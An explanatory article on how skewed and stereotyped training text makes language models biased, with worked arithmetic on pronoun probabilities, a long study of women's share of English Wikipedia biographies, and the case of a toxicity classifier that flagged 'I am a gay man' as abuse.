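# How Imbalanced and Stereotyped Training Data Makes Language Models Biased

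## How a model picks up the proportions of its text

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the start of a sentence. Developers run the program over a very large collection of texts, called the corpus, and adjust it when its predictions are wrong. People have written far more about some groups than about others, and the corpus reflects this imbalance. By one count, for instance, 15.5% of the biographies on English Wikipedia, a standard part of such corpora, were about women. Researchers call a model biased when its output systematically treats social groups differently, and they attribute part of that bias to imbalances and stereotypes in the text.

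People now use language models to write, answer questions, screen job applications and moderate online discussion, so bias in the models has practical effects. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) divides these into representational harms, such as stereotyping, insulting or omitting a group, and allocational harms, in which members of a group lose jobs, care or other resources. Either kind of harm can start with the proportions of the text a model is trained on.

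### From corpus to model

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage. Developers split the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, judgments by people or programs about which answers are better, and tasks whose results a computer can check.

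The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They were then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material rich in mathematics, code and question answering, followed by up to 100 billion more that included many long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The institute released the data for every stage. Most developers do not, so outsiders cannot count what their models learned from.

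A classifier instead sorts texts into classes, such as abusive and harmless. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, so it picks up the proportions within each label. If an identity term, meaning a word that names a social group, occurs mostly in comments labelled as abuse, the term itself raises a text's abuse score. One toxicity classifier scored "I am a gay man" as abuse. This is a false positive, a harmless text wrongly marked as harmful.

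The reason a base model reproduces frequencies lies in the quantity that pretraining minimises. This quantity, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p over the corpus, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. Suppose that among sentences about physicists the next word is "she" in 15.5% of cases and "he" in the rest. A model that gives "she" the probability q has an average loss of

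−0.155 log q − 0.845 log(1 − q),

and this is smallest when q is exactly 0.155, where it comes to 0.431 (in natural logarithms). An even-handed model with q at one half does worse, at 0.693. So does a model that all but rules out women, with q at 0.01: its loss is 0.722. Training pushes the probability towards the share in the text, from both sides.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model approximates the distribution of its training text, and that minimising cross-entropy naturally produces a close match between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Post-training such as reinforcement learning (training by rewards) can break this match by pulling the probabilities away from the text. The paper reprints a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, in which the base model's confidence on multiple-choice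 questions agreed well with how often it was right.

Simple measures such as word counts can predict much of a model's output even in contexts longer and more varied than "the physicist said that". Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 versions of models saved at different points in training. They predicted the probability each model gave to a word from three measures: how frequent the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close it is in meaning to its context. After the earliest steps of training, these measures always explained at least half of the variance, and at a peak early in training they explained between 86% and 98%. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules from counts of word sequences in the training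 text. The rules gave the same top prediction as the model 79% of the time on a set of simple stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

Counts in the training text are a good first approximation to a model's output, but a rougher one for large models than for small ones. In the comparison by Michaelov and colleagues, the fit fell furthest for the largest models. They also found that models give frequent words more probability than the preceding words justify, which would tend to favour "he" because it is more common than "she". *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) counts 29.6 million uses of "he" and 16.2 million of "she" in Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of novels, so "she" makes up 35% of the total for the two words.

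### Three faults in a corpus

A group is underrepresented in a corpus when texts about it make up a smaller share of the data than a stated reference share, such as one half, its share of the population or its share of an occupation. It is overrepresented when they make up a larger share. A corpus can also stereotype a group, however often the group appears, by portraying it narrowly and linking it to certain traits, roles or settings more than to others. Sampling bias is a skew that arises when the way people collect or filter texts favours some people or subjects.

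*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) lists underrepresentation and stereotyping as separate harms, and some of its examples show why the distinction is useful. If texts about women often use "attractive" but rarely "professional", the portrayal is narrow and can be harmful even if every sentence is kind. In another example, people write "politician" for a man but "female politician" for a woman, so "politician" alone comes to refer to men. Counting hostile sentences would not reveal this pattern.

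Sampling bias concerns how a corpus was assembled, while underrepresentation and stereotypical portrayal concern what it contains. *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of which texts to include or exclude as a separate source of bias. If 15.5% of the biographies in a collection are of women, and a filter keeps 90% of men's biographies but only 60% of women's, the women's share falls to 10.9%. A filter that drops university pages and keeps celebrity news might change how men and women are portrayed without changing how many of each appear. Careful sampling doesn't correct an imbalance in the source, however. News reports mostly discuss and quote men, so a representative sample of them will too.

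To measure portrayal, researchers count co-occurrences, the appearances of two words in the same sentence or document. Raw counts mislead, because a common word co-occurs with everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities that x and y occur, and p(x, y) is the probability that they occur together. If the two are independent, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is zero. The PMI is positive if they occur together more often than they would if independent, and negative if less often.

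Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show what happens when one subtracts the PMI of a word c with men from its PMI with women. The overall frequency of c cancels, and what remains is

log [ p(c | women) / p(c | men) ],

the logarithm of how many times likelier the word is near women than near men. In English Wikipedia as it stood in August 2014 they found a difference of 1.32 for "nurse", which means that the word was 3.73 times as likely near female words as near male ones. The number of women in the encyclopedia does not enter into this figure at all. That makes it a clean measure of stereotype, and it also means that a study which reports nothing else will miss a shortage of women altogether.

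### A worked example with physicists

An invented corpus contains 100,000 biographies, 15,500 of women and 84,500 of men. In both groups 2% are physicists, so there are 310 women physicists and 1,690 men. The PMI between "woman" and "physicist" is zero because women in this corpus are as likely as men to be physicists. Yet only 15.5% of the physicists are women. A model that has matched these proportions gives "she" a probability of 0.155 after a sentence about an unnamed physicist, so a program that always outputs the most likely pronoun outputs "he" every time.

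If the corpus also contains a stereotype, so that only 0.5% of the women are physicists while the men stay at 2%, women's share of the physicists drops to about 4.4%. If the developers then balance the corpus, with 50,000 biographies of each sex, but keep the stereotype, the share rises to 20%, and the most likely pronoun for a physicist is still "he".

| Women in the corpus | Physicists among women | Physicists among men | Women's share of physicists | PMI of "woman" and "physicist" | Likeliest pronoun |
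|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% | 2% | 2% | 15.5% | 0 | he |
| 15.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 4.4% | −1.26 | he |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2% | 20% | −0.92 | he |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 50% | 0 | neither |

In all four rows, the ratio of women to men among physicists equals the ratio of women to men in the corpus, multiplied by the share of women who are physicists divided by the share of men who are. In the second row, that is 0.183 times one quarter. Underrepresentation determines the first factor and stereotype the second, and either alone is enough to produce a male default.

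Adding biographies of women could in principle offset the stereotype, but the corpus would need four biographies of women for each biography of a man before the two pronouns became equally likely for physicists. Women would then make up four in five people in every occupation that the corpus portrays evenly. Correcting only the portrayal also fails, because it gives the same result as the first row.

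Actual models show a male default of this sort. Biester (2025), in *Sports and Women's Sports*, asked models factual questions about Olympic events with separate men's and women's versions. When the question did not specify a gender, the models consistently favoured the men's event. They did not show all the other forms of bias that Biester measured, which fits a default better than a general hostility to women's sport. The result does not establish whether the default came from a shortage of texts about women's events or from texts that treat the men's event as the standard one.

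### Accuracy for rare groups

A model also learns facts less accurately when they appear less often in its training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counts the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with that number, and the relationship was causal as well as correlational. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to perform competitively on questions with little support in the training text. A recent survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), describes the same weakness and adds that models often answer questions about rare subjects with fluent fabrications instead of expressing uncertainty.

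Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the fraction that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem is not about gender or ethnicity, but if people have written little about a group, more of its members' facts will probably appear only once, and the model would then make more errors about them.

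The imbalance even affects how a model processes names. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, keep frequent strings whole and split rare ones into pieces. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 49.8% of those associated with men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of those associated with women. The figure was 47.2% for names associated with White people and 17.6% for names associated with Black people.

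How common a name is strongly predicted whether it would be a single token, but with frequency and length held equal, a male-associated name still had 3.36 times the odds. Nayeem and Rafiei measured how common names were among voters and could not observe how often they appear in text, which may explain the remaining gap. A split name does not prove that a model treats its bearer worse, but the researchers found that among names matched for frequency, length and demographic associations, whole and split names led to systematic differences in the probabilities inside the model for words such as "excellent" and "promising". *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) notes an older finding that the names of women and of non-white people tend to be rare in many datasets, and that models can represent them less efficiently as a result.

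Small counts also make a researcher's measurements less precise. Valentini and colleagues approximate the standard error of a difference in PMI as the square root of 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the two co-occurrence counts. With 78 women and 1,690 men in physics, as in the second row of the table, the women's rate could lie anywhere from a fifth to nearly a third of the men's, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the smaller count.

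### Amplification

A model amplifies a skew when its output is more skewed than its training data. The first physicist corpus has 84.5% men, and always choosing the most likely pronoun turns that into 100%. Most chatbots draw the next word at random according to its probability, which by itself preserves the proportions. However, developers often sharpen the probabilities first to make the output more predictable. Squaring each probability and rescaling, a common degree of sharpening, reduces "she" from 15.5% to 3.3%.

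Much of the early evidence for amplification comes from programs that label images. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) measured how strongly an activity goes with one gender in the model's predictions and subtracted the same measure for the training set, a comparison that later work adopted. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), the training images for activities with a female majority showed women 70% of the time, and the trained model predicted women 90% of the time. The experiment then added new examples to the training data, 80% of them labelled by the model itself, and the share of women reached 97% after 16 rounds. Corpora for language models now include text that other models wrote, so a similar loop could occur there.

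Choosing the likeliest answer explains only part of the amplification. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) set limits on how far predicted gender ratios could stray from those in the training images. The model's underlying probabilities already broke 109 of these limits, and choosing its top answers raised the number to 173. The paper suggests overfitting as a possible cause, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and becomes overconfident. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that the strength of amplification varied with a model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount of training data. Amplification appeared mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing to be classified. So training ideally brings a model's probabilities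 to the proportions in its text, but actual models only approach those proportions and sometimes overshoot them.

### Biased compared with what

Whether a model's output counts as biased depends on the reference share. If women held 25% of physics posts and made up 15.5% of the physicists in the corpus, a model that wrote "she" for 30% of the physicists it invented would overrepresent women relative to both the profession and the corpus. It would underrepresent them relative to an even split.

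Gallegos and colleagues formally define two of these standards. "Equal neutral associations" requires that words for different groups be equally likely in a neutral context, so with two groups the reference share is one half. "Replicated distributions" requires the model's output to match the associations in a chosen dataset. A model trained on lopsided text cannot satisfy both unless something corrects it. Gallegos and colleagues call bias a subjective and normative term and hold that no single specification of fairness fits every use.

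Comparing a model with its training corpus shows how much of a bias the model picked up from the text and how much it added. But matching the corpus does not make a model fair. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023) points out that a bias amplification score of zero means only that the model matches its dataset, which may itself be highly skewed. The corpus is also an unreliable measure of the world, because how often people write about something need not correspond to how often it happens. Stańczak and Augenstein call this "reporting bias". Comparing a model with the workforce therefore requires employment statistics, and even these show only who holds the jobs now, which may partly result from past discrimination.

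Matching a reference share does not show how well a model writes about each group. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, had small language models generate biographies and selected from them to match the training set's proportions of about 75% men and 25% women. They then measured precision, the share of generated texts that fall within the range of real ones, and recall, the share of real texts that fall within the range of generated ones. The gaps between the sexes, which a count of pronouns would not have revealed, reached 25 percentage points in precision and 15 in recall. Precision was mostly higher for women, whose generated biographies were more often plausible, while recall was mostly higher for men, whose biographies covered more of the variety of real lives.

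### Other sources of bias

The corpus is one of several sources of bias that Gallegos and colleagues describe in the development and use of a model. The training procedure can add bias, for example when developers optimise overall accuracy and weight every example equally, because errors on a small group then barely lower the overall score. Tests can hide bias if they represent future users badly or report only an average. Bias can also arise when people use a model in a setting it wasn't designed for.

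In post-training, the model also learns from the opinions of people who write or rate example answers. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) lists this label bias as a separate source of bias. Test sets can have the same faults as a training corpus. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks them for unrepresentative samples, biased annotation and stereotypes in the wording.

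The surveys define terms differently. In *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), "sampling bias" means a mismatch between the groups in the training data and those in the test data, which is narrower than a skew in how people collect text. A more serious problem is that the sources of bias are hard to tell apart from a model's output alone. A chatbot may write "he" for every physicist because of the counts in its corpus, the preferences of its raters or the rule that selects the next word. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the sources and impact of these biases as poorly understood. To attribute a bias to the text, a researcher needs at least a count of the text and a measurement of the model to compare with it, and preferably a second model trained on altered text.

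## Women's biographies on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia is one of the few parts of a training corpus where researchers can count the people described, because each biography has its own page. Volunteers write these pages, and their rules allow a biography only if independent published sources have already covered the person, a condition they call notability. The share of biographies about women therefore depends on the choices of journalists and historians as well as those of Wikipedia's editors.

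### Counting the biographies

The 15.5% figure comes from *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016). Wagner and colleagues started from the 2014 release of DBpedia, a database that marks which Wikipedia articles are about people. They took each person's gender from a list that earlier researchers had compiled by counting words such as "he", "she", "him" and "her" in every article. The list covered 893,380 biographies in English and included only two genders.

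Counting pronouns seems to work as a way to identify the gender of a biography's subject, though it is crude. Field, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, compared the most common pronouns in an article with the gender recorded in Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, and the two agreed in 98.0% of cases. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write Wikipedia articles about women, reports almost the same share of women in a larger count from the same period: 15.53% of 1,445,021 biographies in October 2014.

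For the other language editions, Wagner and colleagues took gender from Wikidata. Among the 20 largest editions, women's share of biographies ranged from 13.2% in German to 22.6% in Korean, with an average of about 17%. On average, 97% of the people in these editions also have an English biography, so the editions are not independent samples.

### A higher bar for women

Wagner and colleagues also asked whether a woman had to be more prominent than a man to get a biography. If editors required more prominence from women, fewer women would qualify, and those who did would be more prominent on average than the men. The researchers measured prominence by counting the Wikipedia language editions that had an article about the person.

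Wagner and colleagues had usable birth dates for 590,741 people. After controlling for profession and decade of birth, they found that women appeared in 13% more language editions than men. This result came from people born since 1900. Among people born earlier, women appeared in about 4% fewer editions, and Wagner and colleagues did not claim that these women faced a higher standard for inclusion.

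The effect was clearest among the least prominent people. Of those born since 1900, 45% of the men but only 40% of the women had an article in just one language. Men outnumbered women in this group by 5.62 to 1, compared with the 4.94 to 1 expected by chance. As a rough estimate, the bar kept out about 7,000 women, which is how many more women with an article in a single language it would take to raise the women's figure to 45%. Adding them would increase women's share of all biographies of people born since 1900 from 16.8% to 18.1%. A bar that affects only the least prominent people therefore explains little of the gap. A bar that kept out women at every level of prominence could explain more, but comparing averages would not detect it.

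Google searches supported the idea only weakly. In a sample of 5,245 people, women's names passed Google's threshold for search volume in 1.93 regions on average and men's in 1.51, but the median was zero for both. Wagner and colleagues could not adjust this comparison for profession or year of birth. Women on Wikipedia tend to have been born more recently than men, which may be why people searched for them more.

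Even if women had to be more notable than men to get a biography, the test cannot show why. Editors have to rely on published sources, so if newspapers profile a woman only when she is exceptionally successful, editors who treat everyone alike will produce the same pattern. Wagner and colleagues also considered that editors, who are mostly men, may favour people like themselves, and that men may be more likely to write articles about themselves. They left the choice between these explanations to later research. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that men and women on three outside lists of notable people were equally likely to have a Wikipedia biography. That is some evidence against bias among editors, unless the people who compiled the lists had already held women to a higher standard.

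### Words typical of women's biographies

To study how the articles portray women and men, Wagner and colleagues ranked the words and two-word phrases in each article's introduction by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each gender. They sorted the 200 highest-ranked terms for women and the 200 for men by topic. Among people born before 1900, terms about family, gender and relationships made up 15% of the women's list and 2% of the men's. The three terms most typical of women were "her husband", "women's" and "actress", and the three most typical of men were "served", "elected" and "politician".

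Among people born since 1900, the figures were 9.5% for women and 3% for men, and the difference was not statistically significant. The figure for women was still higher, so the result is weak evidence that the contrast has disappeared. The percentages are shares of lists of distinctive terms, such as 30 of the 200 terms for women born before 1900, and do not measure how much text editors devote to marriage and children. The word "women's" remained near the top of the later list, probably because people write "women's team" but often just "team" for men, much as they write "female politician".

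Wagner and colleagues also looked for a subtler bias. According to a theory in social psychology, people describe the successes of their own group and the failures of other groups in general terms ("he is a bad actor") rather than as single events ("he failed in this play"). Because adjectives tend to generalise, the researchers counted how many of the positive and negative words in each introduction were adjectives. Adjectives made up 28.0% of the positive words for men and 25.5% for women, and 13.5% of the negative words for men and 13.7% for women. Both differences fit the theory, and similar ones remained after controls for profession and century of birth, but they are very small.

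Links between articles showed a larger gap than the number of articles did. Among biographies of people born since 1900, 16.8% were about women. In the men's biographies, which make up most of the text, only 10.5% of links to other biographies led to women, compared with 45.1% in the women's biographies.

Many of the differences in vocabulary come from occupation. After 1900 the terms most typical of men were "played", "league" and "football", which are common in biographies of footballers. In *Wikigender*, Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés (2022) therefore selected equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, 187,698 people in all. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's gender from common adjectives in the introduction, where random guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 54.6% of the time, and 62.9% when it also used nouns, with words such as "actress"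 made neutral. "Beautiful" and "romantic" were among the adjectives most strongly associated with women, and "offensive" and "defensive" among those most strongly associated with men. Their lexicon classifies "offensive" as negative, but here it probably refers to positions in sport. They did not balance the sample by year of birth, so some of the remaining difference may reflect changes in writing over time.

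### Matching each woman with a similar man

Field and colleagues controlled for much more than occupation. They collected 444,045 English articles about living people in March 2020, leaving out very short ones. Wikipedia's editors file each article under categories, such as "Pixar people" and "Directors of Apple Inc." for Steve Jobs. For every woman, the researchers used a program to look for the man whose categories were most like hers.

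"Most like" was hard to define. Counting shared categories favours men who have many categories, and their articles tend to be longer. Dividing that count by the man's number of categories favours men who have few. Field and colleagues first gave rare categories more weight, because two people filed under "American short story writers" have more in common than two filed under "Living people". As a compromise, they then divided the weighted count by the sum of 0.7 times the average number of categories (9.3) and 0.3 times the man's own number. The divisor is 15.5 for a man with 30 categories and 9.5 for a man with 10, so having three times as many categories lowers his score by a factor of 1.6 instead of 3.

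They tested the method on random groups of articles, where a good method should find nearly identical partners, and it did best overall. After they discarded pairs that shared fewer than two categories, 64,828 of the 108,915 women still had a match.

| Average per article | Women | Matched men |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 668.9 | 792.4 |
| Number of edits | 126.1 | 147.2 |
| Age of the article in months | 110.6 | 128.7 |
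| Language editions | 5.4 | 6.1 |

Most of the sports terms disappeared from the top of the men's list, and "him", "himself" and "wife" took their place. "Husband" stayed on the women's list. Most married women have husbands and most married men have wives, so "husband" and "wife" would distinguish women's biographies from men's even if editors gave equal space to everyone's marriage.

The differences in length, edits and languages remained after the matching, but article age may explain part of them. Women's articles were 14% younger and had 14% fewer edits, so both groups averaged about 1.14 edits per month.

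The result for languages is the opposite of what Wagner and colleagues found. Field and colleagues point out that they used a different method, covered only living people and excluded unfinished articles, and that Wikipedia had changed. Both results could be right, because volunteers created many biographies of women between 2014 and 2020. If they used a lower standard of notability, the new articles would have covered less widely known women. Editors in other languages had also had less time to translate these articles.

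Matching also changed the results for ethnic minorities. Articles about Asian Americans were longer on average than articles about Americans whom editors had not placed in any minority category, most of whom were white, but shorter than matched articles from that group (792 words against 854). Articles about African Americans were also longer before matching, but afterward the difference in length was not significant. African American women had biographies in 1.29 fewer languages on average than similar American women outside the minority categories. A comparison of all women with all men would not have shown this difference.

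The portrayal of transgender and non-binary people was narrower. "Personal Life" sections took up 8.5% of the articles about non-binary people, compared with 2.7% of matched articles, and 7.3% of the articles about transgender women, compared with 1.9%. These sections were often about the person's gender identity. The samples were small (127 and 134 pairs, respectively), but this text clearly and repeatedly connects a group with one subject.

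Matching is the right method for finding out whether editors treat similar people differently. It is less suitable for predicting what a language model will learn, because developers do not match biographies before training on them, so the unmatched counts are closer to what the model receives. If editors assign categories differently to men and women, a comparison matched on those categories will still reflect that difference. Field and colleagues do not present their results as proof of cause and effect.

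### The share since 2014

According to Women in Red, 435,186 of the 2,135,812 biographies on English Wikipedia (20.38%) were about women as of 20 June 2026. The share passed 20% in December 2024, which Smith, in *Celebrating a Milestone*, attributes to a global effort over nearly ten years. *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (October 2026) cites a Wikimedia Foundation estimate of 19% but does not name a language edition.

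Women's share of all biographies changes slowly because the total includes biographies written since 2001. Women were the subjects of 27.4% of the biographies that English Wikipedia gained between September 2015 and the end of 2025, and 28.3% of those it gained in 2025. If editors kept adding biographies at the 2025 rate and in the same proportions, women's share would reach a quarter in about 47 years and could never exceed 28.3%.

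Part of the recent increase in women's share of biographies comes from a decline in new articles about men. English Wikipedia gained 25,113 biographies of women in 2019 and 18,164 in 2025, a fall of 28%. The gain in all other biographies fell by 42%, from 79,869 to 45,950, so women's share of new biographies rose.

Biographies of athletes account for much of the remaining gap. In a 2023 analysis that Women in Red reproduces, Andrew Gray counted the biographies of living people by decade of birth, with and without athletes.

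| Decade of birth | Women, all biographies | Women, athletes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 21.1% | 24.7% |
| 1960s | 23.0% | 27.8% |
| 1970s | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| 1980s | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| 2000s | 25.1% | 54.0% |

Among people born in the 1990s, athletes make up 85% of the biographies, and only about a fifth of those athletes are women. Women are half of the non-athletes. The overall share of women therefore does not reflect the large differences between subjects. These biographies could teach a model to expect "he" for a young footballer but not for a young singer. In the same table, women are only a quarter of the non-athletes born in the 1950s, a gap that sport does not explain.

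### Sources, editors and deletions

Women in Red, a Wikipedia project that began in July 2015, keeps long lists of women who have no article. Its name refers to Wikipedia's red links, which lead to articles that do not exist yet. The project reports more than 255,000 new biographies of women since it started, but a program compiles that total from Wikidata and counts new biographies regardless of who wrote them. The total therefore does not show how many would have appeared without the project.

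Evidence from narrower groups suggests that campaigns to add women's biographies work. ThePrint reports that male biology professors were significantly more likely than their female colleagues to have a biography until 2018, but that the reverse was true by 2022, and it credits Women in Red and similar projects. Dolan (2026), in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*, notes that the research covers top universities in the United States, so it may not hold for other academics. Sandra González-Bailón and Isabelle Langrock studied edit-a-thons, events at which volunteers write articles together, and compared the results with 8,000 other biographies. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia’s Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*, the events produced new articles about women and increased the number of views.

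Campaigns to add biographies of women can only use existing sources, which include biographical articles in scholarly journals. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* traces the gender of the subjects of such articles from 1945 to 2014. At first, over 90% were about men. Women's share rose until around the 1970s and then stayed at about 20% overall, but it was only 14% in the life sciences and just over 12% in technology and the physical sciences. An editor who chose subjects from these articles without regard to gender would write about women at close to Wikipedia's present rate. However, most biographies of athletes and actors draw on other sources, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

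Publicity also affects who gets an article. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reviewed a study of which scientists have biographies in the German edition. Networking multiplied a scientist's odds of having one by 1.43, and social media activity multiplied them by 1.25, on the study's scales. If men and women differ in how much they network or use social media, a gender gap can arise without any editor considering gender.

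Wikipedia editors repeatedly rejected draft biographies of the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland before she won the Nobel Prize, according to *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap*. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi studied the debates in which editors decide whether to delete an article, and found that women made up about 19% of biographies but 25% of the pages nominated for deletion (Fortune, 2021). By those figures, a woman's biography was about 1.4 times as likely as a man's to be nominated.

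Women were the subjects of 24% to 28% of the biographies added to English Wikipedia each year from 2017 to 2020. If editors mostly nominate recent articles for deletion, women's biographies would make up about 25% of nominations even without bias. Testing for bias would require comparing men's and women's articles of the same age and with equally good sources. Even a fair rate of nominations would slow the campaigns down, because volunteers have to spend time defending what they wrote.

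Few of the editors are women. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) examined 800 cases of an editor's work on an article, and in 14.2% of them the editor publicly identified as female. The true share could differ because some editors do not state their gender. *Exploring the gender gap in the Spanish Wikipedia* (Minguillón, Meneses and colleagues, 2021) found that 11.6% of the editors it analysed were women. Yet Wagner and colleagues counted a larger share of women's biographies in the Spanish edition (18.2%) than in the English one (15.5%). The figures come from different years, but they provide no evidence that the share of women among editors determines the share among biographies.

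### Wikipedia's weight in a training corpus

How much these biases affect a language model depends on how much of its training text comes from Wikipedia. The share was large for early models such as Google's BERT, released in 2018, which trained only on Wikipedia and BookCorpus and got about three quarters of its words from Wikipedia. Two years later, Wikipedia made up about 3% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3, even though OpenAI used each article about three times.

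Corpora have since grown much faster than the encyclopedia. The articles that Field and colleagues collected averaged 628 words. At that length, the biographies of June 2026 would contain about 1.3 billion words, or roughly 1.8 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in their first stage, so one copy of every biography would make up about 0.03% of that stage. This is probably an overestimate, since the average leaves out the shortest articles. Developers can repeat Wikipedia, but ten copies of the biographies would still make up only about 0.3%. Other websites also copy and paraphrase Wikipedia's articles, and that text would enter a corpus as ordinary web pages.

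Women's share of the biographies can differ from their share of the text because articles vary in length. Field and colleagues found that women's articles were shorter than those of matched men. If that gap held across all biographies, the 20.4% that are about women would contain 17.8% of the words. Earlier studies without matching found that women's articles were longer on average, which would put their share of the words above 20.4%. A count of biographies also omits mentions of women and men in other articles, such as those about films, wars and companies.

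Wagner and colleagues did not train any model or measure any model's output, so their count cannot show whether a model that uses "he" more often than "she" learned this from Wikipedia's biographies or from the far larger amount of other text in its training data.

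## The toxicity classifier that marked "I am a gay man" as abuse

Wikipedia editors discuss each article's content on its talk page, and some of their comments are abusive. Researchers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained classifiers on these comments to detect abuse. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the proportions of the training data. They then changed those proportions and retrained the classifier to see whether the fault would shrink.

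### "Gay" in the training comments

The training data consisted of 127,820 comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The raters' instructions defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments.

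What matters to a classifier is the reverse probability, that a comment is toxic given that it contains "gay". This also depends on how common toxic comments are. In a separate test set of 31,866 comments from the same source, 9.6% were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576.

About 640 training comments contained the word "gay", and by this estimate 370 of them were toxic and 270 harmless. A program that looked only at that word and called every comment containing it toxic would be right more often than not.

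The classifier was a neural network that could take into account the words around a term like "gay". But a network learns to do this only if ignoring those words causes errors in training, and Dixon and colleagues argue that the training data had too few harmless comments containing "gay" to cause those errors. Length made the problem worse because toxic comments tend to be short, so a five-word sentence containing "gay" resembled the toxic examples in both length and vocabulary.

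Bringing the toxic share of comments with "gay" down to 9.6% would take about 3,200 more harmless examples. To get the number for any term, subtract its frequency in all comments from its frequency in toxic comments and multiply by the size of the dataset, here 127,820 × (0.03 − 0.005). The overall share of toxic comments cancels out, so this estimate, unlike the 58%, does not depend on the figure from the test set. The two frequencies in the table come from Dixon and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

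| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | 3,196 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | 307 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 767 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% | 77 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | 128 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% | 26 |
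| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% | 256 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% | 128 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% | 0 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | 0 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% | 0 |

Adding 26 for "islam" brings the total to about 4,900, two thirds of which comes from "gay". Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 examples. The two totals are closer than the rounded figures can guarantee, since "3%" could mean anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, which could shift the estimate by about 640 examples in either direction.

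### Adding harmless text

The scarcity of harmless talk-page comments containing these words had caused the problem, so Dixon and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia's articles and assumed that they were harmless. They had 1,000 of the passages labelled as a check, and 99.5% were non-toxic. For the terms with the largest imbalances, they added passages until the toxic share of examples containing each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, so that short harmless examples would offset short toxic ones.

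The researchers trained a control version with 4,620 passages chosen at random from Wikipedia articles, to check whether adding that many harmless passages would make the classifier more lenient, whatever words they contained. They trained the original, control and repaired versions ten times each, because chance in training can produce different classifiers from the same data.

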